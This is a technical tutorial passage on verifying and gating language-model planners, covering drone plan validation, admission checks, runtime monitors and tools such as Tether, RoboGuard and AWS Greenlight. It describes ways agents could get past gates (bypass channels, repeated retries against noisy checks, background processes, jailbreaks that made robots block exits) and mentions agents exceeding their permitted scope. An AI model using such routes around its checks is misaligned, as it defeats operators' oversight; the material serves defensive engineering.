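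The safeNLP benchmark shows how narrow current results for language are. Researchers take a sentence and generate variations with the same meaning. A separate language model converts each version into a list of numbers, and the researchers draw the smallest box that contains all the lists. The verifier then checks that a classifier with 4,000 parameters gives the same label everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. Researchers are now working on larger models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), a paper by members of the NeuralSAT team on methods for verifying large GPT models.

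For now, checking each plan is the practical choice. It doesn't matter to a validator how large the planner is.

### From the plan to the run

A perfect planner would still leave the flight itself uncertain, because the drone may use more battery than the action model predicts. Let *k* be the ratio of actual to modelled consumption on every flight, with photos costing what the model says. A trip that starts with 100 units, with modelled flight costs *F* and photo costs *P*, ends with 100 − *kF* − *P* units. The battery rule therefore holds as long as

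*k* ≤ (80 − *P*) / *F*

The first trip of the repaired plan, to A and B, has *F* = 50 and *P* = 4, so *k* can be at most 76/50 = 1.52. The second trip, to C, has *F* = 40 and *P* = 2, so *k* can be at most 1.95. The whole plan is safe up to the smaller limit, 1.52. The table compares this plan with the others, rounding the limits down.

| Plan | Total use in the model | Lowest reading in the model | Largest safe *k* |
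|---|---|---|---|
| One loop through all three sites | 86 | 14 | 0.92 |
| A and B, then C | 96 | 46 | 1.52 |
| A, then B and C | 96 | 36 | 1.26 |
| One trip per site | 106 | 58 | 1.95 |

The last three plans are all valid, but they tolerate very different amounts of error in the model. The most robust plan also uses the most energy. No plan can do better than 1.95, because the drone has to fly to C and back on a single charge.

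The margin is reliable only if nothing else is wrong. Suppose the battery is worn and holds only 85 units when fully charged. If the flights use as much energy as predicted, the drone returns from A and B with 31 units. If the battery is sound but the flights use 1.4 times the predicted energy, it returns with 26. Either error alone is harmless, but together they leave the drone with 11 units, well below the limit.

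**Stale information.** The planner's information can be correct at first but go out of date before the plan is carried out. The corridor from B to base may be open when the validator checks the plan but closed when the drone arrives. The same can happen to the software agent in the airline plan described earlier. If it looks up the booking's age at 23 hours and 55 minutes and the customer takes ten minutes to confirm, the booking passes the plan's test but is over 24 hours old when the agent cancels it, which breaks the policy. The remedy is to check again immediately before the action, or to have the cancellation tool do so itself.

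A correct plan can fail when actions take longer than it assumes. Suppose the corridor from C to base closes 30 minutes into the mission, and the plan has the drone landing after 28. If everything takes 10% longer, the drone is still in the corridor when it closes, even though it carried out every action correctly and in the right order. Engineers can replace each fixed duration with a range and check whether the plan works for every combination of durations. If it doesn't, the plan may need a branch, such as waiting at C when the drone is running late.

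**The executor.** The executor may depart from a correct plan, as it probably did in the SOTERIA experiment.

A camera may report that it took a photo when the image is blank, or a motor may fail. The action model used so far does not include such faults, so checking a plan against it cannot account for them.

An engineer can add any of these possibilities to the model and verify the plan again, but each addition makes the search larger and leaves fewer acceptable plans. If the engineer lets *k* range up to 2, no plan for the full mission passes verification. The engineer must always assume some limit on what can go wrong, which is why monitors also test the model's assumptions during the flight.

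### Remote Agent: a fault in the executor

In May 1999, NASA let software called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft more than 100 million kilometres from Earth. One component turned mission goals into plans, another (the executive) carried them out, and a third diagnosed faults. None of them used machine learning, but they divided the work the way a modern planner and executor do.

Early in development, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues translated part of the Remote Agent's executive by hand into the language of the model checker SPIN (*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, 2000). The executive ran many tasks at once, and SPIN explored the different orders in which their steps could interleave. It found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

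During the flight, Remote Agent failed to turn off the spacecraft's ion engine when the plan called for it. The cause was a deadlock in the executive, in which tasks wait for each other forever. One task checked whether anything had changed, found that nothing had, and prepared to wait for a signal. The signal came between the check and the wait, so the task missed it and waited indefinitely.

One of the five errors found before the flight had this same pattern. The developers had fixed that error, but the deadlock occurred in a related part of the executive that the first study had not modelled. After the flight, a team that had not been told the cause built a new model of the suspect code and quickly found the error with a model checker.

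The method worked both times it was applied, but it was not applied everywhere it was needed. The planner's output was not at fault, and plan validation could not have revealed the problem, because such validation rests on the assumption that the executor will carry out each action when its turn comes.

### Perseverance: checking by simulation

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars. These were the first AI-planned drives on another planet, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Human planners normally study the terrain and mark waypoints. For these drives, Anthropic's Claude models did that work, using orbital images and terrain slope data.

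Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover live, so the team had to check the commands before the drive. They ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

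Engineers then reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Claude had not seen the images from the rover's own cameras, which showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow passage more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. During the drive, the rover could also use AutoNav, its onboard system for steering around obstacles between waypoints.

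Neither account mentions a formal proof. A simulation calculates what happens under particular conditions, and using 500,000 variables describes those conditions in great detail but does not increase the number of runs. Model checking covers every run of a model, but that model is usually much simpler. For a drive over sand, a detailed simulation may well be the better choice, since nobody has a simple model of how a wheel sinks. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in soft sand in 2009 and never drove again.

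The main weakness of a simulation, like that of a proof, is that it depends on its model. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the *sim-to-real gap*, and Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. AI models can't yet dependably judge whether a robot's real actions succeeded. In one test that Li and colleagues cite, the best of 13 models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. The two Mars drives succeeded, but two successes after careful human review can't establish how often unreviewed routes would be safe.

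### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees from individual plans to the effects of advanced AI systems on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a framework with three components:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
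- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

For the drone, these would be the action model, the four rules and the validator. The proposal, however, is meant to cover highly capable systems and severe harms. Its world models may be probabilistic, so a guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director.

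The most common objection is about the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to reason from. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is very hard to obtain. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, makes a similar point about proposals that depend on proofs about biology. The speaker compares the knowledge those proposals would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

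The drone example partly answers Dickson's objection. The drone's guarantee needs only an upper limit on energy consumption, which engineers can estimate from test flights without a complete theory of wind and batteries. Even a crude model is enough if it overestimates consumption. This works because the danger depends on one measurable quantity. Nobody knows of a comparable quantity for whether a new molecule is harmless or how a piece of writing will affect its readers, and these are closer to the harms that the proposal's supporters worry about most. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger for those uses than for a drone or a power grid.

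In the comments on Dickson's essay, a supporter of formal verification replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety can be verified. The results for neural controllers give this some support. In one problem from Sasaki and colleagues, where a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and about two seconds to verify one trained to be robust. Robust training made the network easier to analyse, but it doesn't make the model of the robot or its surroundings more accurate.

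The same commenter expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would open up many applications in safety. AI models have since written most of the proofs for at least one verified planning tool, so proofs may well be getting easier to produce. Easier proofs will help wherever a good model of the environment already exists, but someone still has to measure physical conditions such as the wind.

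Another commenter strongly favours *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a proof of some property, such as the absence of a particular security flaw, but still called the proposals that Dickson criticizes "wildly unrealistic". The speaker in the FAR.AI talk likewise welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety. One reason is that if some developers limited themselves to systems they could verify, others would still build more general ones.

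## Admission checks before a plan or action runs

Nobody can yet prove that a language-model planner will always propose safe plans, so each proposal needs a check that decides whether it may run. This *admission check*, or gate, sits between the planner and the system that carries out the action, such as a motor controller or a payment system, and passes on only the actions it approves.

### What a gate needs and what it can do

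A gate needs the exact proposal, the action model, the rules and an estimate of the current state. Some rules also require the history. For example, to enforce "no photo of C before one of A", the gate must record which photos the drone has taken.

The state estimate should include its uncertainty. If the battery gauge shows 61 units but may be off by up to five, the gate has to check the plan against every level from 56 to 66.

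The simplest gates either admit a proposal or refuse it. Others can replace it with a similar one that follows the rules, ask a person, or take another measurement before deciding. After a refusal, the planner may try again or a fallback may take over. Engineers also have to choose what happens when the gate can't reach an answer in time. Refusing is usually harmless for a bank transfer, but it may not be for a drone in the air, which drains its battery even while it hovers.

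### Checking the plan, each action, or both

For the earlier loop base–A–B–C–base, with every corridor open, a check of the whole plan refuses it before take-off because the model predicts that the drone will land with 14 units of battery. The gate could instead receive one action at a time and test only whether that action would take the battery below 20 units.

| Proposed action | Battery afterwards | Battery test | Battery if the drone then goes straight home |
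|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to A | 85 | Admit | 70 |
| Photograph A | 83 | Admit | 68 |
| Fly to B | 63 | Admit | 48 |
| Photograph B | 61 | Admit | 46 |
| Fly to C | 36 | Admit | 16 |
| Photograph C | 34 | Admit | 14 |
| Fly to base | 14 | Refuse | 14 |

The gate admits every step up to the photo at C, and none of these steps breaks the rule. From C, flying to base would leave 14 units and flying to B would leave 9, so the gate refuses both flights and the drone is stranded.

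A better gate tests whether each action is *viable*, meaning it follows the rules and leaves a safe fallback available. If the drone's fallback is to fly home by the open route that uses the fewest units, it must have at least 35 units after any action that leaves it at A or B, and at least 40 after any that leaves it at C. This gate refuses the flight from B to C while the drone can still get home on its remaining 46 units.

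The viability test checks only safety. A drone that flew back and forth between base and A all day, recharging each time, would pass at every step. Finding out whether a mission takes all three photos requires checking the whole plan.

A check before each action, however, can use in-flight measurements instead of the predictions that a check before take-off relies on. Suppose a headwind makes every flight use 1.6 times the predicted energy. The repaired plan, which visits A and B on the first trip, passes the check on the ground, but the drone would return from that trip with only 16 units. A gate that compares the energy used on the first leg with the prediction can correct its estimates for the remaining legs. After the photo of A, the drone has 74 units. Flying to B would leave 42, and flying home from there would leave 18, so the gate blocks the flight to B and the drone flies home from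 A, arriving with 50. It can still complete the mission with one trip per site.

Doing both checks combines these advantages, and SOTERIA does both for software agents. Agents that choose each step as they go have no complete plan to check, so they must rely on the check before each action.

### Why repeated attempts matter

Retries are harmless only if the gate is exact. Many gates only estimate viability, for example by running a few simulations or scoring the proposal with a trained network, and these estimates are sometimes wrong. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show how quickly these errors can add up.

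In their example, a gate tests each candidate action with a separate noisy measurement and wrongly admits a nonviable one 5% of the time. Suppose that every candidate is nonviable and the planner keeps submitting new ones until the gate admits one. The probability that at least one of *n* candidates gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Attempts | Probability that a nonviable action runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
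| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

The planner doesn't have to be malicious. Trying again after a rejection is how most generate-and-check loops work.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the gate either erred on every candidate or on none, the probability would stay at 5%. If the errors never coincided, it would reach 50% after ten attempts and 100% after 20. An engineer usually doesn't know which case applies, so a 5% error rate per candidate gives no useful limit for a planner that can retry freely.

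### Certifying the whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate compute in advance the set of actions it would admit in the current situation, then admit a proposal only if it is in that set. The set is sound if it contains no nonviable actions.

Their first theorem states that, for a single decision, the highest probability with which any planner could get a nonviable proposal executed is exactly the probability that the set fails. The proof has two steps:

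1. Only proposals in the set can run. If a nonviable proposal runs, the set must have contained it, so the set failed.
2. Imagine a planner that can see the true state and the whole set. Whenever the set contains a nonviable action, this planner proposes it. It therefore succeeds every time the set fails.

Real planners have less information than the one in step 2, so they can do no better than it does. Retrying doesn't help them either, because if the set contains no nonviable action, they cannot find one however many proposals they make.

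For the gate with the 5% error rate, such a set consists of everything it would admit. With 50 independent candidates, that set fails 92% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take an error rate of about 0.1% per candidate. A language model can easily write more than 50 different plans, which would require an even lower rate.

The paper's remedy is to move the uncertainty from the actions to the state. The gate keeps a range of possible states that very probably includes the true one, and admits only actions that are viable in all of them. Suppose the drone is at B and its gauge shows 68 units, give or take five. Flying to C is viable only with at least 65 units. The true level could be 63, so the gate excludes that flight. Flying to A or to base is viable at every level from 63 to 73, so the gate admits both. As long as the true level is within the range, every admitted flight is viable,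 however many the planner proposes.

### The bound for a whole mission

For a mission with *T* decisions, Wan and colleagues prove that, whatever the planner does,

P(the system ever breaks a rule) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

Here ᾱₜ is an upper limit on the probability that the set fails at decision *t*. The last term, η, is the remaining risk in the safety case that engineers prepared beforehand, such as the chance that the fallback fails. With nine decisions at 0.1% each and an η of 0.1%, the bound is 1%. With 1,000 decisions at 0.1% each, the sum reaches 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

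Long missions need a different guarantee. Suppose the range of states includes the true state throughout the mission with probability at least 1 − Γ, and the gate calculates the set of actions without randomness or approximation that could add a bad action. The limit is then Γ + η, with no added term for each decision. Keeping Γ small over a long mission may require wider ranges, which leave fewer actions in the set.

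Neither formula includes the planner, so an operator could retrain or replace it mid-mission without changing the bound. A worse planner would be refused more often and complete fewer missions.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The paper is a preprint labelled as a draft, and it reports no experiments. Its proofs are only a few lines long because the assumptions contain most of the difficulty.

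The central assumption is that engineers already have a correct safety case for the fallback and for viable actions. The theorem assumes that, except with probability η, a run is safe if it consists only of viable actions and properly timed fallbacks. The paper doesn't explain how to work out which actions are viable. This takes simple arithmetic for the drone, but it may be the hardest part of the design for a robot in a crowded kitchen.

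The second is *no bypass*. The planner must have no way to reach the motors except through the gate. It must also be unable to weaken the gate through what it reports. Wan and colleagues give the example of a shortcut that skips the check when the planner reports high confidence. A planner that always reported high confidence would never be checked.

The range of states also has to be valid for every possible planner. A range calibrated on flights with one planner may not hold for another, because the second planner may take the drone into conditions that the first one avoided. A hard limit on the gauge's error doesn't have this problem. The theorem also covers only one gate, so it doesn't apply directly if, for example, separate gates control the motors and the radio.

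### When two states look the same

A gate can't be both safe and useful if it can't tell a safe state from a dangerous one. Suppose the drone is at B with either 70 units or, because of a faulty gauge, 60 units that look like 70. Flying to C is viable in the first state but not in the second. The second theorem states that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

where ᾱ is the probability that the set fails in the dangerous state, β is the probability that the gate leaves out the flight in the safe state, and δ measures how different the two states look to the gate. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any observation in the two states, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the gate can always tell them apart.

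If the readings are identical in both states and the operator accepts a 5% risk in the dangerous state, the gate has to refuse the flight at least 95% of the time in the safe state. With a δ of 0.3, it has to refuse at least 65% of the time. No decision rule can avoid this, because the limit comes from the information available.

The drone can still operate safely. Flying home is viable in both states, so the gate can always admit it. A battery test before take-off might also rule out the dangerous state, or a second gauge might raise δ.

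### Gates for robots

In 2023, a Brown University team described Safety Chip, an early example of such a check for robots that use language-model planners. People state constraints in ordinary language, and Safety Chip translates them into temporal logic. During the task, it removes actions that would break a constraint and explains the violation so that the planner can try something else. The team tested it in a simulated household and on a real robot.

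Fixed constraints work less well when what counts as dangerous depends on the surroundings. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, give the example of a construction site, which a delivery robot should avoid but a disaster-response robot may have to enter. Their system, RoboGuard, writes new formal rules for each scene:

1. Before deployment, a designer supplies general rules, such as "do not block exits", and a description of the robot.
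2. During operation, the robot sends RoboGuard a map of nearby regions and objects.
3. A separate language model applies the general rules to the map and writes specific ones in temporal logic, such as "avoid this hallway".
4. RoboGuard translates the proposed plan into temporal logic too, and a synthesis algorithm constructs a plan that obeys the safety rules and otherwise stays as close to the proposal as possible.

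The language model in step 3 never receives the user's prompt, so it isn't directly exposed to *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Earlier work had used jailbreaks to make robots block emergency exits and agree to deliver bombs. In jailbreak tests in simulation and on a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92% to below 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans.

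The synthesis algorithm can guarantee only that the final plan obeys the rules from step 3. If the language model misinterprets a general rule, or the map leaves out a person, the plan can satisfy every formula and still be dangerous. The reported percentage measures how the whole system performed against particular attacks, so it doesn't put an upper limit on the risk from other planners or scenes the way Wan and colleagues' bound would.

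### Tether: checking what a command does

A software agent with access to a command line is harder to check than one that calls a few well-defined tools. A command such as "run this script" reveals almost nothing about which files the script will read or where it will send them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system. A tracer records the command's calls to the operating system, and a proxy holds back any network requests. The policy engine then checks the observed behaviour. Tether copies the changes to the real system if the engine finds no violation, and discards them if it does.

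In the paper's main example, an agent may read a confidential inventory file but must not send it to an outside website. It runs three commands:

1. Upload a harmless report to the website. Tether allows this.
2. Copy the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, and changes the report's label from "public" to "sensitive".
3. Run the upload command again. Tether blocks it.

The first and third commands are identical, so a gate that checked only the text would treat them the same. Labels also follow the data through any number of intermediate copies. If a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data may have passed between them, even if none did.

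The rules are written in Lean, which allowed the researchers to prove seven general properties of their 24-rule policy. One is that secret data never leaves the local network. The proof covers sequences of allowed actions of any length, but those are abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload", which the tracer infers from what the program did. The proof therefore depends on several things outside it:

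| What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The rules prevent the stated harms | Proof in Lean |
| The policy engine follows the rules | The same Lean definitions run as the engine, which relies on Lean's compiler and runtime |
| The tracer reports the right actions | Testing |
| Commands can't escape from the temporary copy | Trust in the operating system and the sandbox |

To test the tracer, Sistla and colleagues generated chains of file operations with known correct results, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared the results. They also had a Gemini 3.8 Flash agent try to get past Tether on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the researchers fixed the problems it exposed, such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names. A policy proof could not have found these bugs, because the rules worked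 correctly on incomplete information.

The researchers then replayed recorded agent sessions from two coding and system-administration benchmarks. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
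| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The 100% applies only to sessions in which Tether can trace and model every action. The comparison excludes sessions with background processes or database queries, although a stricter policy can block many of those outright. It also excludes attacks that depend on the meaning of what the agent writes, such as malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of sessions on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a language model to inspect the content.

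The false-alarm rate may be optimistic too. The researchers refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones, and they don't report holding out separate sessions for the final test.

### AWS Greenlight and the limits of a policy proof

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built similar gates into its cloud products. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a service that intercepts tool calls and checks them against rules written in Cedar, the company's policy language. AWS also uses these rules to hide tools that an agent could never be allowed to call. It later added Dogwood, a language for rules about sequences of actions.

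Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview in December 2026, adds automated reasoning about the rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then checks the rules for conflicts and for ways an agent could exceed its approved access. Once a team has approved the rules, software outside the agent checks each tool call against them and blocks violations. Agents can reach only the tools and network destinations the team allows.

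In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman argues that small error rates are unacceptable in long tasks. He says an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. If errors are independent, the chance is about 37%. He also says the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation".

That claim is too strong, because the language model may still draft a rule that the company didn't want. AWS makes the narrower claim, in Computertrends' Czech report on the launch, *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, that the proof holds only for the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-technology company LoanLogics plan to use Greenlight, but the launch coverage gives no measured error rates.

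### Changes after the check

An action can be viable when the gate checks it and dangerous by the time it runs. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. Checking immediately before the action shortens the gap. An approval can also expire after a few seconds or apply only while certain conditions hold. These measures don't help with changes that happen during the action.

For those, the gate needs a stricter definition of viability. Suppose one of the drone's five corridors may close while the drone is elsewhere and stay closed. The drone then needs enough charge to get home the long way round, which means at least 55 units at A or B and 60 at C. In the first repaired plan, the drone photographs A and B and then C, and it meets these limits throughout. In the second, it photographs A on one trip and B and C on the next, and would reach C with 58 units. If the corridor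 from C to base closed, the drone would have to return through B and would land with at most 18 units. The stricter gate rejects that flight, although the plan is valid if nothing changes.

Tether largely avoids this problem for files because it runs the command in the temporary copy, checks the effects, then commits those same effects. It checks each network request against what the command has done so far, but it can't take back a request it has forwarded if the command later breaks a rule. A drone can try out a flight beforehand only in simulation.

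### Ways around the gate

An admission check can block only the actions that pass through it. Security engineers call it *incomplete mediation* when some actions can bypass the check. AWS's gateway, for example, checks the requests that agents send to it. If an agent also has a password for the company's database and can connect directly, the gateway never receives its database requests. On a drone, the bypass might be a maintenance port or a second program that can send commands to the motors.

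Even a carefully designed gate can have gaps of this kind. Tether traces ordinary read and write calls, but some Linux programs can transfer data without them, through shared memory or an interface called io_uring, so Tether blocks both. Its tracer also stops when the main command finishes, so a process left running in the background could act unobserved unless the policy forbids such processes.

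AI agents acted outside their permitted scope in several incidents in 2026, so engineers should test the assumption that no action can bypass the gate. One way is to set the gate to refuse everything and then have people and agents try to act, since any action that succeeds must have bypassed it.

### Wrong refusals

A gate that refuses everything would have a perfect safety record, so a gate's safety figures mean little without its rate of wrong refusals. Some wrong refusals come from uncertainty. If the drone at B actually has 68 units, it could safely fly to C, but the gate with the imprecise gauge has to refuse.

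Others come from how the gate observes actions. Of the 74 harmless sessions that Tether blocked, 17 involved reading files marked as secret or sensitive, often through a search command that opened every file in a folder. The tracer can't determine whether the agent used what it read. Another 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, and the researchers consider those blocks justified. Asking the user may be better than refusing outright in such cases.

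When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose one session in 1,000 is an attack, and a gate blocks every attack and 4.7% of harmless sessions. In 1,000 sessions, it would block one attack and about 47 harmless sessions, and the person reviewing the blocked sessions might start to approve them without looking.

Before accepting a proposed rule, a team can use Greenlight to see which recorded calls the rule would have blocked. This can reveal wrong refusals on work the agent has done before, but not on tasks it has never attempted.

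## Monitoring rules and assumptions during execution

An admission check relies on predictions about what an action will do, while a runtime monitor reads events as they happen and compares each one with a rule. For the drone, each event could contain its position, battery level and any photo it has just taken.

### Turning a formula into a monitor

Partway through a run, a monitor has only the events so far. It reports that a rule is *kept* if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, *broken* if no continuation does, and *undecided* otherwise. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, call these verdicts true, false and inconclusive, and give a procedure for turning a temporal formula into a monitor. They work with infinite runs. For finite runs, an engineer can proceed as follows:

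1. Translate the formula into an automaton that moves to one definite next state after each event. Some of its states are *accepting*, which means that the run would satisfy the formula if it ended there.
2. For each state, list the states that the automaton could still reach, including the state itself.
3. Label the state "kept" if every state on its list is accepting, "broken" if none is, and "undecided" if the list contains both kinds.
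4. During the run, move to the next state after each event and report its label.
5. When the run ends, report "kept" if the current state is accepting and "broken" if it isn't.

The first three steps take place before the flight. During the flight, the monitor stores only the automaton's current state, so processing each event takes very little computation. *LTL3 Tools*, a software package based on the work of Bauer and colleagues, automatically generates such automata from formulas.

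The battery rule needs two automaton states, "no violation yet" and "violation". The photo rule needs eight, one for each combination of photos taken so far, and the return rule needs two, "at base" and "away". The table shows the end of a flight that follows the plan the validator rejected, base–A–B–C–base.

| Event | Battery | Battery rule | Photo rule | Return rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph B | 61 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
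| Fly to C | 36 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Photograph C | 34 | Undecided | Kept | Undecided |
| Fly to base | 14 | Broken | Kept | Undecided |
| Mission ends | 14 | Broken | Kept | Kept |

The return rule stays undecided even after the drone lands, because it could take off again. On a good flight, the battery rule would also stay undecided until the end.

The battery verdict comes too late to help, since the violation was already unavoidable at C. A monitor that combines the automaton with the action model can give that verdict at C, because the model rules out continuations in which the battery recharges in mid-air.

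### Rules that stay undecided

A monitor can never refute the liveness property "the drone eventually photographs C" while the run continues, since the drone might still take the photo. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. If the rule is "the drone photographs C within 30 minutes of take-off", the monitor can report a violation as soon as 30 minutes have passed without a photo of C.

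*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a countdown automaton for rules of this kind. One of its traffic rules requires a car to start moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The automaton is idle until both conditions hold. It then counts down from *K* = 100 in steps of a tenth of a second, and returns to idle if the car moves. If the countdown runs out, the automaton enters a violation state and stays there.

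As printed, the automaton allows one step too many. It starts with *K* steps left and reports a violation only when another step passes with none left, so a response *K* + 1 steps after the trigger still counts as on time. This hardly matters for a ten-second limit, but another of the paper's rules allows only two steps, which the error extends to three. Starting the countdown at *K* − 1 would fix it. *Monitoring of real-time properties*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, gives a construction with the same three verdicts for temporal formulas with time limits in general.

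Some formulas never produce a verdict. For example, if a delivery service has no planned end, a monitor for the rule □◇atBase, "the drone always eventually returns to base", will report "undecided" forever, because at any point the drone might keep returning forever or might never return again. A formula is *monitorable* if, at every point in a run, some continuation would lead to a verdict. The rule "the battery never falls below 20, and the drone eventually photographs C" is monitorable on infinite runs because the battery could fall below 20 at any time and violate it, even though no finite run can prove that the rule holds.

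An engineer can replace □◇atBase with "the drone returns to base at least once every two hours", a rule whose violation a monitor can detect. This rule is stricter, so the operator should confirm that it is the intended one.

### Measuring the distance to a violation

"Undecided" covers both a full battery and one that is one unit above the limit. A quantitative monitor reports the margin instead. For □(battery ≥ 20), the margin at each step is the battery level minus 20, and the result for the whole run is the lowest margin so far. For an "eventually" rule, the result is the highest margin so far.

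Suppose the drone flies the first trip of the repaired plan, to A and B, and every flight uses 1.4 times the predicted energy:

| Event | Battery | Current margin | Lowest margin so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Fly to A | 79 | 59 | 59 |
| Photograph A | 77 | 57 | 57 |
| Fly to B | 49 | 29 | 29 |
| Photograph B | 47 | 27 | 27 |
| Fly to base | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| Recharge | 100 | 80 | 6 |

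The drone follows the rule, but the operator can see that it came within six units of a violation. The margin of 27 at B leaves out the flight home, so it looks more comfortable than it is.

Margins are also hard to compare across rules, because one may be in battery units and another in metres. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of REDriver, a driving monitor that warns when a margin falls below a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 0.4, REDriver gave no advance warning in three of their seven test scenarios.

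### Rules, progress and assumptions

So far, the monitors have checked the mission rules. A monitor can also check whether the plan is on schedule, and whether the assumptions behind the earlier proof still hold. Take the earlier headwind, in which the drone uses 1.6 times the predicted energy, and suppose it increases power to keep its speed. It reaches A on time, with 76 units left:

| Monitor | Test | Result at A |
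|---|---|---|
| Rules | Has the battery fallen below 20? | No, it is at 76 |
| Progress | Has the drone reached A by the planned time? | Yes |
| Assumptions | Has the flight used at most 1.52 times the predicted energy? | No, it used 24 units and the limit is 22.8 |

The drone is beyond the repaired plan's safe limit of 1.52 and will land with 16 units if it continues. The assumption monitor warns two legs before the drone breaks the battery rule.

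Progress monitors detect other faults. When a deadlock kept Remote Agent from turning off its spacecraft's engine, the executor stopped carrying out the plan. A time limit on each step reveals this kind of fault even if nobody anticipated the cause.

### ModelPlex: checking whether the model still fits

Engineers can write assumption monitors by hand, but they may overlook an assumption that the proof depends on. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive the monitor from the verified model. ModelPlex monitors check the controller's decisions and, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), also check compliance with the rest of the model.

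The method begins with a proof that every run of the model is safe. At runtime, the monitor takes two successive measurements, *x* and *x*⁺, and checks whether any run of the model leads from *x* to *x*⁺. If one does, the real system has behaved like the model, and the safety proof covers the new state. For example, suppose a quantity *x* in the model changes at the rate *x*² + *x*. Starting from 2, *x* can only grow, so a next measurement of 3 fits the model but 1 does not.

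Searching for a suitable run during a flight would take too long. ModelPlex therefore uses a proof, completed in advance, to reduce the question to simple arithmetic. The drone's case is easy enough to do by hand. Let *c* be the predicted cost of a leg, and *b* and *b*⁺ the battery levels before and after it. Suppose the model allows any consumption from 0.8 to 1.52 times the prediction. A leg fits the model if

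there is some *k* from 0.8 to 1.52 such that *b*⁺ = *b* − *kc*

Eliminating *k* gives a condition that the monitor can evaluate directly:

*b* − 1.52*c* ≤ *b*⁺ ≤ *b* − 0.8*c*

Here are two legs of a flight in which the headwind gets stronger after A. Between the legs, the drone uses 2 units to photograph A.

| Leg | Battery before | Allowed afterwards | Actual | Fits the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
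| Base to A | 100 | 77.2 to 88 | 78 | Yes |
| A to B | 76 | 45.6 to 60 | 44 | No |

If the drone skips the photo of B, flies straight home and again uses 1.6 times the predicted energy, it will land with exactly 20 units. If it takes the photo first, it will land with 18. But if the wind drops, it could take the photo and still land with 27. The alarm means the proof no longer guarantees a safe flight, and a violation may or may not follow.

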